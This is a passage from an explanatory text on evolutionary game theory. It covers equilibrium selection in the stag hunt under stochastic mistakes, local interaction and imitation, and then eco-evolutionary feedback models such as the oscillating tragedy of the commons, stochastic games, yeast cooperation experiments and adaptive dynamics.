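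Skyrms's argument also depends on the meeting pattern staying the same. Withholders gain by finding helpers, and if they get better at it, r falls. Once r is below one third, helping dies out. An explanation of human cooperation that relies on assortment therefore has to show what sorts people and why withholders cannot evade the sorting. If people choose their partners by reputation, helping affects which partners a person gets later, so a causal reasoner who cares enough about the future has a reason to help. Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory recommend different acts only where helping is a sign of a good partner but does not help cause the person to get one.

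## Which equilibrium a population reaches

In the ultimatum game, a population's starting point determined whether its members kept making fair offers. The past can matter just as much in games with no dominated strategies for selection to eliminate, where more than one equilibrium can last. Evolutionary stability was an earlier way of choosing among equilibria, but in many games several equilibria are evolutionarily stable.

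The standard example is the stag hunt. Each of two people decides whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or hare, which either can catch alone. The payoffs to the person named on the left are:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 |

If both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare, a player who switches alone does worse. Stag and hare are therefore both ESSs, although everyone does better in a population that hunts stag. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium *payoff-dominant*.

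Let x be the share of stag hunters. Hunting stag earns 4x on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag hunters earn more only when they make up more than three quarters of the population. Under the replicator equation, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(4x − 3). A population that starts with 80% stag hunters ends up all stag, and one that starts with 70% ends up all hare. The starting points that lead to a state make up its *basin of attraction*. Hare's basin covers three quarters of the possible shares, and stag's covers one quarter.

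Hare is also the *risk-dominant* strategy, Harsanyi and Selten's term for the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Against such an opponent, hare earns 3 on average and stag earns 2. In a two-strategy game of this kind, the risk-dominant strategy always has the larger basin of attraction.

The philosopher David Lewis thought of conventions as solutions to coordination problems like this one. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) notes that later work has focused on how groups reach these solutions through learning and cultural evolution. The replicator equation only partly explains this, since it takes the group's starting point as given.

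### A population that makes rare mistakes

An ESS resists a few mutants, but over a long enough time, mistakes will sometimes coincide and carry a population from one basin into another. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, introduced a concept of stability for populations that chance keeps disturbing. Two papers then applied it to people learning a game. In Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, strategies spread according to their current success while mutations continually interfere. In Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, people know only part of what others have done, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make a mistake. Shalizi, reviewing a book by Young, explains that a convention in this model is a state in which everyone has made the same move for as long as anyone can remember, and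 nobody would gain by deviating alone.

For example, in a group of ten people, each person's payoff is the average from hunting with each of the other nine. At every step, one person chosen at random reconsiders their strategy. With probability 1 − ε, that person adopts the better reply to what the other nine are doing, and with probability ε adopts the worse one by mistake.

The group has eleven possible states, from no stag hunters to ten, and each step changes the number by at most one. The group's next state depends only on its present state and on chance, which makes the process a Markov chain.

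Suppose first that nobody makes mistakes. Hunting stag is a person's better reply if at least seven of the other nine hunt it. When the group has eight or more stag hunters, anyone who reconsiders chooses stag. When it has six or fewer, anyone who reconsiders chooses hare. With seven, a hare hunter sees seven stag hunters and switches to stag, while a stag hunter sees only six others and switches to hare, so the group can move in either direction. It always ends up all stag or all hare and stays there.

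Once people make mistakes, the group can get from any state to any other. Over a very long time, it spends a fixed fraction of its time in each state, wherever it started. These fractions are the Markov chain's long-run distribution.

The group needs three uncorrected mistakes to get from all stag to the tipping point at seven stag hunters, and seven to get there from all hare. These two numbers determine how long the group spends in all hare relative to all stag. In the long run, the group moves from any state to the next as often as it moves back. Between all hare and seven stag hunters, each step up is a mistake, with probability ε, and each step back is a correct choice, with probability 1 − ε. Each of these seven steps up therefore multiplies the time spent by ε/(1 − ε). For the last three steps, from seven to ten stag hunters, the factor is inverted. The number of people who could make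 each move also matters, but its effects cancel over the whole route. The group therefore spends ((1 − ε)/ε)⁴ times as long in all hare as in all stag, where the exponent is seven minus three.

If one choice in a hundred is a mistake, the group is all hare about 90% of the time, and most of the rest of the time it has only one or two stag hunters. It is all hare 96 million times as often as it is all stag. If one in a thousand is a mistake, it is all hare 99% of the time. A state is *stochastically stable* if the fraction of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate approaches zero. Here, all hare is the only stochastically stable state.

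By the same reasoning, a larger population leaves stag only if about a quarter of its members make mistakes, and leaves hare only if about three quarters do (25 and 75 in a population of 100). Mailath and colleagues showed that in large populations playing a symmetric two-strategy game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. This is also the equilibrium that pays more if the two strategies have the same worst payoff, as in the earlier game of As and Bs, where a mixed pair earned nothing. In the stag hunt, however, the worst payoff is 0 for stag and 3 for hare, and the population ends up at hare, where everyone earns 3 instead of the 4 they could have earned at stag.

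The all-stag state is an ESS and attracts nearby states under the replicator equation, but it is not stochastically stable. Foster and Young emphasised that their concept of stochastic stability differs from both of the other properties. Like the classical rules, it excludes some equilibria, but Blume points out that players only imagine the mistakes in those rules, whereas here the mistakes are real shocks that move the population. Researchers use a similar method to rank trained AI policies, as a later section describes.

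### How long the wait is

Suppose the ten people start by hunting stag, each reconsiders about once a day, and one choice in a hundred is a mistake. On average, they take about twelve years to switch to hunting hare and then about a billion years to switch back to stag.

With 100 people, the same calculation gives about 10²³ years to move from stag to hare, far longer than the age of the universe. The prediction that they will end up hunting hare is mathematically correct but has no practical meaning. Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem and, according to Weidenholzer's *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010), illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, which is widely regarded as inefficient but has too many users for independent experiments to replace it in any reasonable time.

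*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) distinguishes four time spans. In the short run, a population stays near where it started, and in the medium run it begins to respond to selection. In the long run it may reach an equilibrium, but its starting point determines which one. History stops mattering only in what they call the ultralong run, after shocks have repeatedly moved the population from one basin of attraction to another.

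Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that the time evolution takes to determine a population's equilibrium depends on who meets whom. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people do, but evolution is more likely to determine the outcome when people interact with a few neighbours.

If 100 people stand in a circle and each hunts only with the person on either side, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour earns 2 on average and would earn 3 from hare. So if someone in an all-stag circle switches to hare by mistake, both neighbours will want to switch too. If one of them does so before the first person switches back, the circle has two hare hunters side by side. Neither has a reason to go back, and the group grows at both ends. With the same rate of mistakes as before, hare takes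 over the circle within weeks. A patch of stag hunters in an all-hare circle shrinks from its ends, so at least half the circle would have to make mistakes before stag had a chance of taking over.

Weidenholzer explains in a survey that the expected wait no longer depends on population size, because the spread starts from a small cluster. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, showed that people who interact only with neighbours and reconsider in random order will coordinate on the risk-dominant strategy, even without continuing mistakes. A circle in which everyone hunts stag would still need a first mistake to move away from stag. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that universal risk-dominant play is stochastically stable on any network if people play best replies and all mistakes are equally likely.

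The circle therefore makes the prediction relevant to large populations, but it also makes stag hunting more fragile. A hundred stag hunters who all hunt with one another could in practice continue forever, but in a circle they would soon switch to hare. In games with more than two strategies, the circle can also change the prediction. Weidenholzer gives an example from Young in which the strategy that wins on a circle differs from the one that wins when everyone meets everyone.

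### Which mistakes are likely

Comparing the counts of 25 and 75 assumes that every mistake is equally likely. Suppose instead that people make mistakes with probability ε when everyone hunts hare but only ε⁴ when everyone hunts stag (one in ten thousand if ε is one in ten), perhaps because people who are doing well experiment less. In the population of 100, the 25 mistakes needed to leave stag then have probability of order ε¹⁰⁰, and the 75 needed to leave hare have probability of order ε⁷⁵. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time hunting stag.

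Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved a general version of this. If the modeller can choose how the probability of a mistake varies from state to state, then for any long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes, some choice of small probabilities brings the population's long-run behaviour close to that pattern. But if people who hunt stag always made mistakes a hundredth as often as people who hunt hare, hare would still win in the limit. For stag to win, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow without bound as mistakes become rarer.

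Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull replied in 1998 by asking why anyone would make more mistakes in one state than in another. They assumed that avoiding mistakes takes effort. A player who switches by mistake loses 1 when everyone hunts stag and 3 when everyone hunts hare. People will therefore be more careful when everyone hunts hare, which makes that state even harder to leave, so evolution again favors the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result comes from assuming that people focus on payoff losses when choosing how careful to be, not from the effort of avoiding mistakes.

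Blume's log-linear rule has the same tendency. The probability of choosing a strategy is proportional to e^(β × payoff), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 2, about 12% of choices are mistakes when everyone hunts stag, and about 0.25% when everyone hunts hare.

Some people deviate on purpose. Someone who hunts stag among hare hunters may hope that others will follow, since everyone would then be better off, but someone who hunts hare among stag hunters can have no such hope. If people deviated only in this hope, the population would eventually leave hare and would never leave stag. Van Damme and Weibull's assumption is reasonable for slips of attention but less convincing for experiments or protests.

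Which equilibrium wins also depends on which mistakes are possible. Weidenholzer describes Kim and Wong's result that adding a single dominated strategy can change the winner. Suppose the 100 people can also start fires. A hare hunter loses 300 for each fire-starter they meet, stag hunters earn nothing from meeting one, and a fire-starter always loses 400, which is worse than either kind of hunting. If one person in an all-hare population starts fires by mistake, the average payoff from hare falls below zero, while stag earns zero and becomes the better reply for everyone. One mistake is now enough to leave hare, but leaving stag still takes about 25, so stag wins even though hardly anyone ever starts fires. On the circle, a fire-starter affects only the two neighbours, and Weidenholzer found that in large populations the risk-dominant equilibrium still wins when such strategies are added.

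### Copying, moving and muddling through

In these models people know what the rest of the population is doing and usually choose the best reply. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, instead assumed that people meet one random partner each round and judge strategies by the payoffs they actually earned. They found that the population then ends up at the equilibrium with the higher payoff, even if the other one is risk-dominant.

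Suppose that 100 people hunt hare and that two of them switch to stag by mistake. The chance that the two hunt together is 1 in 99. If they do, they earn 4 each, everyone else earns 3, and those who reconsider copy the stag hunters. If they don't, they both earn nothing and go back to hare. Two mistakes and some luck are therefore enough to leave hare. If people copy the individual who earned most, leaving stag takes 50 mistakes, because with fewer, at least two stag hunters must meet, and they earn more than anyone hunting hare. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, people instead copy the strategy with the highest average payoff, and leaving stag takes mistakes by about a fifth of the population. The population also reaches stag much sooner than it reached hare when everyone played best replies, because reaching stag takes only two mistakes however large the population is. A catalogue summary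 of their paper describes convergence as relatively fast.

Their result relies on people changing strategy after very few hunts. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, note that who happens to meet whom matters little if people have many meetings between strategy changes. Two stag hunters who each hunted with many of the 100 before reconsidering would average a payoff of about 0.04, so neither would be worth copying.

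Population size also matters, even if people reconsider after every hunt. With 1,000 people and one mistake in a hundred, about ten people hunt stag by mistake at any time. Their average payoff exceeds 3 only if at least eight of them happen to hunt with one another, which almost never occurs. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that the long-run outcome in this kind of model depends on both the population's size and its rate of mistakes. Stag wins if mistakes become rare enough in a population of fixed size, but not necessarily in a large population with a fixed rate of mistakes.

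Imitation can also change what happens on the circle. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer studied people who copy whichever neighbour earned most in total. If each person hunts with one neighbour on each side, hare still wins. But if each hunts with three on each side, six adjacent stag hunters are enough to spread stag through the whole circle. The middle two each have five stag-hunting neighbours and earn 20 in total, while every hare hunter earns 18, so the hare hunters next to the group copy them. With the same neighbourhoods, hare spreads if people choose best replies instead.

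In models by Jörg Oechssler and Jeffrey Ely, which Weidenholzer surveys, people can also choose whom they meet by moving to another location. A hare hunter's neighbours then leave instead of switching to hare, so the population gathers where people hunt stag. If some people cannot move, both conventions can persist.

In Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo's model, people pay to form links with partners. If a link costs 2.5, a person who pays for all their links gains 0.5 from each as a hare hunter. As a stag hunter, the same person gains 1.5 from each link with another stag hunter and has no reason to link with anyone else. Hunting stag is therefore better once more than a third of the population does it. With the stag hunt's payoffs, the population reaches the stag equilibrium, which pays more, when a link costs between 2 and 3, and the hare equilibrium when it costs less than 2.

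Binmore and Samuelson kept random meetings but replaced careful choice with what they call muddling. From time to time, a person compares their recent reward, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed level they aspire to. If it falls short, they abandon their strategy and copy that of a randomly chosen member of the population, occasionally making a mistake. Binmore and Samuelson had studied this model with Richard Vaughan, and they report that over the long run it approximates the replicator dynamics.

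A muddling population can leave an equilibrium after a single mistake, because ordinary learning then moves people in the wrong direction often enough to carry them across the threshold. This can take much less time than in models where mistakes alone must move the population that far. The population can also spend most of its time at a different equilibrium than in those models. If people aspire to 3.5 and luck makes little difference to their rewards, hare hunters are almost always dissatisfied, while stag hunters are satisfied whenever more than seven eighths of the population hunt stag. Below that level, everyone keeps giving up and copying at random, so the shares drift until stag hunters are common enough to be satisfied. The population therefore spends most of its time hunting stag. If the chance of giving up instead falls steadily from 50% at a reward of 0 to 30% at a reward of 4,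 the population spends most of its time hunting hare.

### Coordination in the laboratory

*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly played a three-player coordination game with a payoff-dominant equilibrium and a risk-dominant one. Fixed groups quickly reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually reached the risk-dominant one.

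Ellison's model predicts the result on the circle. The result in the fixed groups is harder to reconcile with a theory of best replies and random mistakes. With the stag hunt's payoffs, a group of three needs one mistake to leave stag and two to leave hare, so hare should win there too, and quickly. Perhaps it didn't because people in fixed groups were thinking ahead, not simply replying to what others did last. They can influence the same partners in later rounds, so playing the riskier strategy may be worthwhile if it encourages the others. On a circle, each neighbour also has someone else to consider, so such encouragement is less effective.

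*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* cites network experiments by Damon Centola and colleagues as consistent with the prediction that an innovation first takes hold in one neighbourhood and then spreads. The experiments support Ellison's account of how a change travels, but they are weaker evidence about which equilibrium prevails in the long run, because a theory of what happens as the probability of mistakes approaches zero covers far more rounds than anyone plays in a laboratory.

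### Whether the problem is solved

Hare can also prevail when players make no mistakes. *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) studies fully rational players whose payoffs change at random and who can switch strategies only at random moments. Backward induction alone then forces them to coordinate on the risk-dominant equilibrium. The model still needs a source of randomness, in this case the changing payoffs.

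Binmore and Samuelson think a theory should be sensitive to these details. If the way people learn affects which equilibrium they reach, then the institutions in which they learn must matter, and a theory that ignored them would be wrong. They argue that modellers should derive their equations from explicit assumptions about how individuals learn, and they hope eventually to model how the learning rules evolve too. In the narrow class of rules they studied, they found conditions under which the rules that resist invasion lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, though in other cases they do not.

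This is a good defence of the method, but it concedes that the payoff table does not determine the equilibrium. In these models, selection also depends on assumptions about why people deviate, how often they reconsider, whom they meet and whom they copy. Researchers can investigate these assumptions, which is an advantage over the classical theory's single rational prediction, but they cannot infer them from the game. Bergin and Lipman's theorem means that a modeller who is free to choose the pattern of mistakes can justify almost any stable outcome. The argument for risk dominance is strongest in small groups and among neighbours who respond to what others are doing and make mistakes at random. In a large population that mixes freely, past behaviour is usually a better guide to which equilibrium people will play.

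## Games in which strategies change their own payoffs

In the stag hunt, a stag is worth 4 to each successful hunter however many stags people have already killed, though real hunters can run out of stags. Nearly every game so far has had fixed payoffs like this, and only the shares of the strategies changed. Biologists call it *eco-evolutionary feedback* when strategies change the environment and the environment in turn changes the strategies' payoffs. The classic case is what Garrett Hardin named the *tragedy of the commons* in 1968, in which each herder gains by grazing more animals on a shared pasture and together they ruin the grass.

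### Cooperators, defectors and a pasture

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added an equation for the environment to the replicator equation. They describe the environment by a number n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). Each extreme has its own payoff table, and in between, each payoff is the average of the two, with weights 1 − n and n. In their first example, the rich environment has Axelrod's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the depleted one has the same payoffs with the rows swapped:

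| | Depleted: meets a cooperator | Depleted: meets a defector | Rich: meets a cooperator | Rich: meets a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Defection strictly dominates in the rich environment, and cooperation strictly dominates in the depleted one. This could be true of bacteria that make a nutrient and leak some of it. Making the nutrient may give them an advantage when it is scarce, but it wastes resources when the nutrient is plentiful.

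Let x be the share of cooperators. If strategies and environment change at comparable speeds, the equations are:

- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)
- dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

The top line is the replicator equation for two strategies. The factor (1 + x)(1 − 2n) is the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors', so cooperators spread when n is below one half. In the bottom line, cooperators restore the environment in proportion to their share x, and defectors degrade it in proportion to theirs, 1 − x. θ is how much a cooperator restores for each unit a defector degrades. The factor n(1 − n) slows the change near either extreme and keeps n between 0 and 1. If θ is 2, the bracket equals 3x − 1, and the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

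Suppose a third of the population cooperates and the state of the environment, n, is 0.1. Cooperators earn 1.07 more than defectors, so they spread, and the environment starts to recover. By the time n reaches one half, 82% cooperate. The two strategies now earn the same, but with so many cooperators the environment keeps improving, and defectors begin to earn more. Cooperators have fallen back to a third of the population when n peaks at 0.9. The environment then declines, and when n is back to one half, only 5% cooperate. Below one half, cooperators earn more again, but there are too few of them to stop the decline until they have grown back to a third, at n = 0.1, and the cycle repeats exactly.

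Oddly for a tragedy, two cooperators in this example earn 5 each in the depleted environment and only 3 in the rich one. In the next two examples from Weitz and colleagues, they earn 4 each in the rich environment and 3.5 in the depleted one.

### When the swings grow and when they die out

The loop closes exactly only because the two tables mirror each other. In general, the outcome depends on four differences between payoffs. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) calls a switch to defection in a rich environment a gold rush, and a switch to cooperation in a depleted one an environmental movement. An individual *leads* either change by switching when everyone else still plays the old strategy, and *follows* it by switching when everyone else already has. The four differences are the gain or loss in payoff from leading and from following each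 change.

Suppose all four of these switches bring a gain. Weitz and colleagues proved that the swings grow if the product of the two gains from following exceeds the product of the two gains from leading. If it is smaller, the population settles. Here are their two examples:

| | Swings grow | Swings die out |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the gold rush** | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Leading the environmental movement** | 0.25 | 0.95 |
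| **Product of the gains from leading** | 0.125 | 2.85 |
| **Following the gold rush** | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Following the environmental movement** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Product of the gains from following** | 0.375 | 1.5 |

When the payoff for following is high, a strategy becomes more attractive as it spreads, and the population overshoots. When the payoff for leading is higher, a strategy's advantage shrinks as others adopt it. With θ = 2, the population in the right-hand column settles at one third cooperators, with n at about 0.40.

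In the left-hand column, the population passes ever closer to four extremes, and stays longer near each one every time: cooperators in a rich environment, defectors in a rich one, defectors in a depleted one, and cooperators in a depleted one. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons, because the environment always returns to near ruin. In a finite population the ruin could be permanent, since the last few cooperators might die by chance at a low point.

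If nobody gains by leading an environmental movement, the environment always ends up depleted, even if cooperators would do better than defectors once others had started. A gain from leading is necessary for recovery but does not guarantee it. Suppose θ is 0.2, so that the environment improves only when more than five sixths of the population cooperates. In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, cooperators in a depleted environment do better than defectors when rare and worse when common, so their share settles at three quarters and the environment stays depleted. Raising a cooperator's payoff against a defector in the depleted environment from 4 to 9 would lift that share to eight ninths, which is enough for the environment to start recovering. As it improves, defection becomes more attractive, and the population settles at five sixths cooperators with n at about 0.21.

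### How fast the environment responds

Weitz and colleagues found that the speed of the environment has no effect on whether the swings grow or die out. Tilman and colleagues found that it is often decisive. The difference is that their environments change by themselves: a fish stock regrows and a pollutant decays. For a pollutant, with x as the share of people who emit little, the equation can be as simple as

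dn/dt = ε(x − n)

where n is again 1 in the best state and 0 in the worst. The environment moves towards a level that matches the present behaviour, and ε is its speed relative to the strategies.

Suppose leading the gold rush gains 2, leading the environmental movement gains 1, and following them gains 1 and 3, respectively. Cycles are possible because the product of the gains from following, 3, exceeds the product of the gains from leading, 2. At the population's resting point, 58% emit little and n is 0.58. If a few more people start emitting less while n stays the same, emitting less becomes more profitable, so still more people switch. But the extra low emitters also improve the environment, which makes high emissions more profitable. When ε is above about 0.065, this correction is fast enough for the population to settle. When ε is lower, the population overshoots and ends up in a cycle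 of fixed size.

Both leading gains are positive in this example. When both are negative, the population ends up either with only low emitters in a clean environment or with only high emitters in a dirty one, depending on where it starts.

In Tilman and colleagues' simplest fishing model, the fleet settles at a stable mix of high and low effort, rather than cycling as boats cut back when the stock collapses and return when it recovers. A boat's profit depends on the stock and its own effort, and other boats matter only through their effect on the stock. Leading a change in effort therefore gains exactly as much as following it. Letting the price of fish fall as the catch rises does not produce cycles either. Cycles can appear if a technique becomes more efficient as more people use it, because following then gains more than leading.

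Tilman and colleagues also explained why speed did not matter in the earlier model. Weitz and colleagues' equation treats every part of the environment as switching from decline to recovery at the same share of cooperators. If different parts switch at slightly different shares, speed matters. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports a similar effect in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with resources that vary from place to place, where the oscillations give way to an equilibrium when the resources update quickly enough.

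### When today's actions decide tomorrow's game

In these models, everyone shares one environment, so a single defector hardly affects it and suffers no more from the damage than anyone else. If defecting earned a higher payoff in every state of the environment, cooperators would die out despite the feedback. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) removed this limitation in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* by giving each group of players its own environment and letting the same players meet repeatedly. In a *stochastic game*, the players' actions in one round affect which game they play in the next.

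In the main example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2 in game 1 but only 1.2 in game 2. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas. The pair plays game 1 next if both have just cooperated, and game 2 otherwise.

Suppose both players use *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if the two did the same thing in the previous round and defects if they did not. They cooperate in game 1 and earn 1 each per round. If one of them defects once, that player earns 2. The two have now acted differently, so both defect in the next round and earn nothing. They then cooperate again, but their mutual defection has put them in game 2, where they earn 0.2 each before returning to game 1. Over these three rounds the possible earnings are:

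| | Cooperate throughout | Defect once |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1 in every round** | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| **Game 2 in every round** | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| **Game depends on last round** | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |

Defecting does not lower a player's payoff in game 1 alone and raises it in game 2 alone, but it lowers it by 0.8 when the games are linked. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 100 whose members imitated more successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Nearly everyone came to cooperate in the linked game, but there was little cooperation in either game alone. Strategies that keep a pair in game 1 earn more over the whole match, so more members copy them, and no one has to foresee the effect on the environment. The match does have to last, because in a related set of simulations cooperation never evolved when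 only the present round counted.

Cooperation also depends on how the games are linked. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight rules under which the number of cooperators in one round decides the next game. Under six of them, players spent more time in game 1 than in game 2, but they cooperated under only two. Under both of these rules, mutual cooperation leads to game 1 and mutual defection to game 2. It doesn't matter which game follows a single defection, because two players using win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round and earn nothing in either game.

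Cooperation is also more common when the environment responds quickly. In a game with four players, 90% of choices were cooperative if any defection immediately cut the benefits of cooperation to their lowest level. The figure was 77% when the benefits fell gradually with the number of defectors, 68% when the loss was delayed, and 15% when the benefits never changed. The effects of information about the environment are less predictable. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that cooperation sometimes requires precise information about the state of the environment, and is sometimes most common when players have none.

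### Yeast that feed their rivals

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, looked for such a loop in baker's yeast. Yeast can live on table sugar if it makes an enzyme that splits the sugar into glucose and fructose. The cell that makes the enzyme keeps about 1% of these simple sugars, and the rest drift away to other cells. Sanchez and Gore mixed cells that make the enzyme with "cheaters" whose gene for it had been deleted, and gave the two strains different fluorescent colours to count them.

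When cooperators are scarce, the liquid contains little glucose, and cooperators grow faster than cheaters because they keep 1% of the glucose they produce. When cooperators are plentiful, every cell has glucose, and cheaters grow faster because they don't bear the burden of making the enzyme. Each day Sanchez and Gore moved a small sample of every culture into fresh food, diluting the cells 667-fold. They followed 60 cultures for five days, or about 50 generations, varying the initial number of cells and the initial share of cooperators.

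Cultures that started with enough cells spiralled towards a state in which 8.6% of the cells were cooperators. The other cultures died out, even as cooperators became a larger share of their cells. In an equation that tracked only shares, this would look like a success for cooperation. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on the research, points out that much of the theory had assumed a roughly constant population size.

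The mixed cultures had only about 3% fewer cells than cultures of cooperators alone, but they were much more fragile. When Sanchez and Gore diluted the cells 32,000-fold for a single day, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed ones died out. Raising the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step killed five of six mixed cultures, but all six survived when the same increase came in two steps.

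The yeast therefore show a feedback between strategies and their environment, but it settles into a steady state instead of swinging endlessly as in Weitz and colleagues' model. In another laboratory experiment, described in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that share a compound they need to survive a lethal stress. Cheaters caused the population to crash, and the crash contributed to the recovery of cooperation. The effect depended on whether the bacteria were spatially constrained and on how essential the compound was.

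### What becomes of the ESS

The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) compares payoffs from a single table, so it can apply to only one state of the environment at a time. In Weitz and colleagues' first example, defection is an ESS if the environment stays rich (n = 1), and cooperation is an ESS if it stays depleted (n = 0). Neither state lasts, because defectors deplete a rich environment and cooperators restore a depleted one.

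One remedy is to test mutants in the environment that the incumbents create. Both strategies fail this test. A population of defectors drives n down to 0, where a rare cooperator earns 1 against the defectors' 0 and can invade. A population of cooperators drives n up to 1, where a rare defector earns 5 against 3. Tilman and colleagues describe the rare cooperator as leading an environmental movement and the rare defector as leading a gold rush. A population can last only if such mutants gain nothing.

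This is not enough for mixed populations. In the pollution example, the mix with 58% low emitters is unstable if the environmental state n is held at 0.58, because extra low emitters would make low emissions more profitable, so the mix fails the usual test for an ESS. Yet if the environment can change, and changes quickly enough, the population returns to this mix after a small disturbance. The mix's stability depends on the strategies and the environment together, and on ε, which is not in the payoff tables.

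### Who sets the feedback

Strategies change the payoffs in these models, but the modeller still decides how. Weitz and colleagues chose the two extreme tables, the straight-line average between them, the value of θ and the form of the equation for n. Strategies can change n but none of these choices, so the model fixes the rule for changing the payoff table instead of the table itself. If that rule also evolved, the model would need a further rule for how it changes.

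The outcome depends on how strategies change the game. Only two of Hilbe and colleagues' eight rules for this sustained cooperation. Whether speed decides the outcome depends on whether the environment also changes on its own. The way players copy one another matters too. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) notes that most of these models use the replicator equation, while *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) obtains cycles of fixed size from a different imitation rule. *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma* (Shuvo and Kabir, 2024) lets players abstain as well as cooperate or defect, and produces chaos, oscillation or coexistence depending on the feedback.

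A modeller can answer the objection by measuring the feedback instead of assuming it. Sanchez and Gore based their yeast model on how growth depends on the density of cooperators, and it correctly predicted a dividing line between cultures that survive and cultures that die out. But the experimenters set part of the feedback rule themselves by choosing the daily dilution, and changing it moved the line. For a fishery or a pasture, the modeller has to find out whether the resource can recover at all. Weitz and colleagues' equation cannot be used to test this, because it assumes that enough cooperators can restore any environment that is not completely depleted.

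## Foresight, invention and one-off encounters

In Tilman and colleagues' fishing model, a boat switches to another level of effort when that level earns more. Real crews can also foresee a collapse, think up a quota that no fleet has tried, and agree on it before the stock has ever run down. This is hard to represent in population models, where strategies spread according to their current payoffs. The strategies must already exist, and the game must recur often enough for differences in payoff to add up.

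### Strategies that nobody has thought of

A population can lack its best reply because no member currently plays it or because the model doesn't include it. In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 6, an all-Dove population lacks Hawk, but the model includes Hawk, so a mutation or an innovative dynamic can introduce it.

Bourgeois, the strategy of fighting as owner and retreating as intruder, is a harder case because no rule for changing the strategies' shares can produce it if the modeller has listed only Hawk and Dove. The prediction of one third Hawks therefore holds only if no animal's behaviour depends on who arrived first.

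Biologists extended the list in the 1990s with a method called *adaptive dynamics*. The strategy is a number, such as how much effort an animal puts in, and mutation can produce any value close to the current one. The modeller starts with a population in which everyone has the value x and asks whether a rare mutant with a slightly higher or lower value would earn more. If a higher value earns more, x rises, and the modeller asks again at the new value.

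Michael Doebeli, Christoph Hauert and Timothy Killingback used the method in 2004 to study partners who share the benefit of their joint effort. Suppose each partner's effort runs from 0 to 1. Each gets a benefit of 6s − 1.4s², where s is their total effort, and putting in effort e lowers a partner's own payoff by 4.56e − 1.6e². In a population where everyone puts in x, a mutant that puts in slightly more gains 1.44 − 2.4x for each extra unit of effort. This is positive when x is below 0.6 and negative above it, so the population moves to 0.6 from either side.

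The population does not stay at an effort of 0.6. When everyone else puts in 0.6, a rare mutant that puts in y earns 0.2(y − 0.6)² more than they do, so mutants with either higher or lower effort spread. The population splits into two groups, and biologists call this split *evolutionary branching*. The groups move apart until 59% put in full effort and the rest put in none, by which point the average payoff has fallen from 3.02 to 2.69. The modeller did not have to list full effort and no effort as the two strategies to compare, because both evolved within the model.

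The modeller did have to choose effort as the trait that varies. Adaptive dynamics also usually assumes that mutants differ only slightly from the residents and that the population settles before the next mutant appears. A fishing fleet might reach a smaller catch by such steps, but not a quota, because a quota is a rule about everyone's catch and not a level of individual effort.

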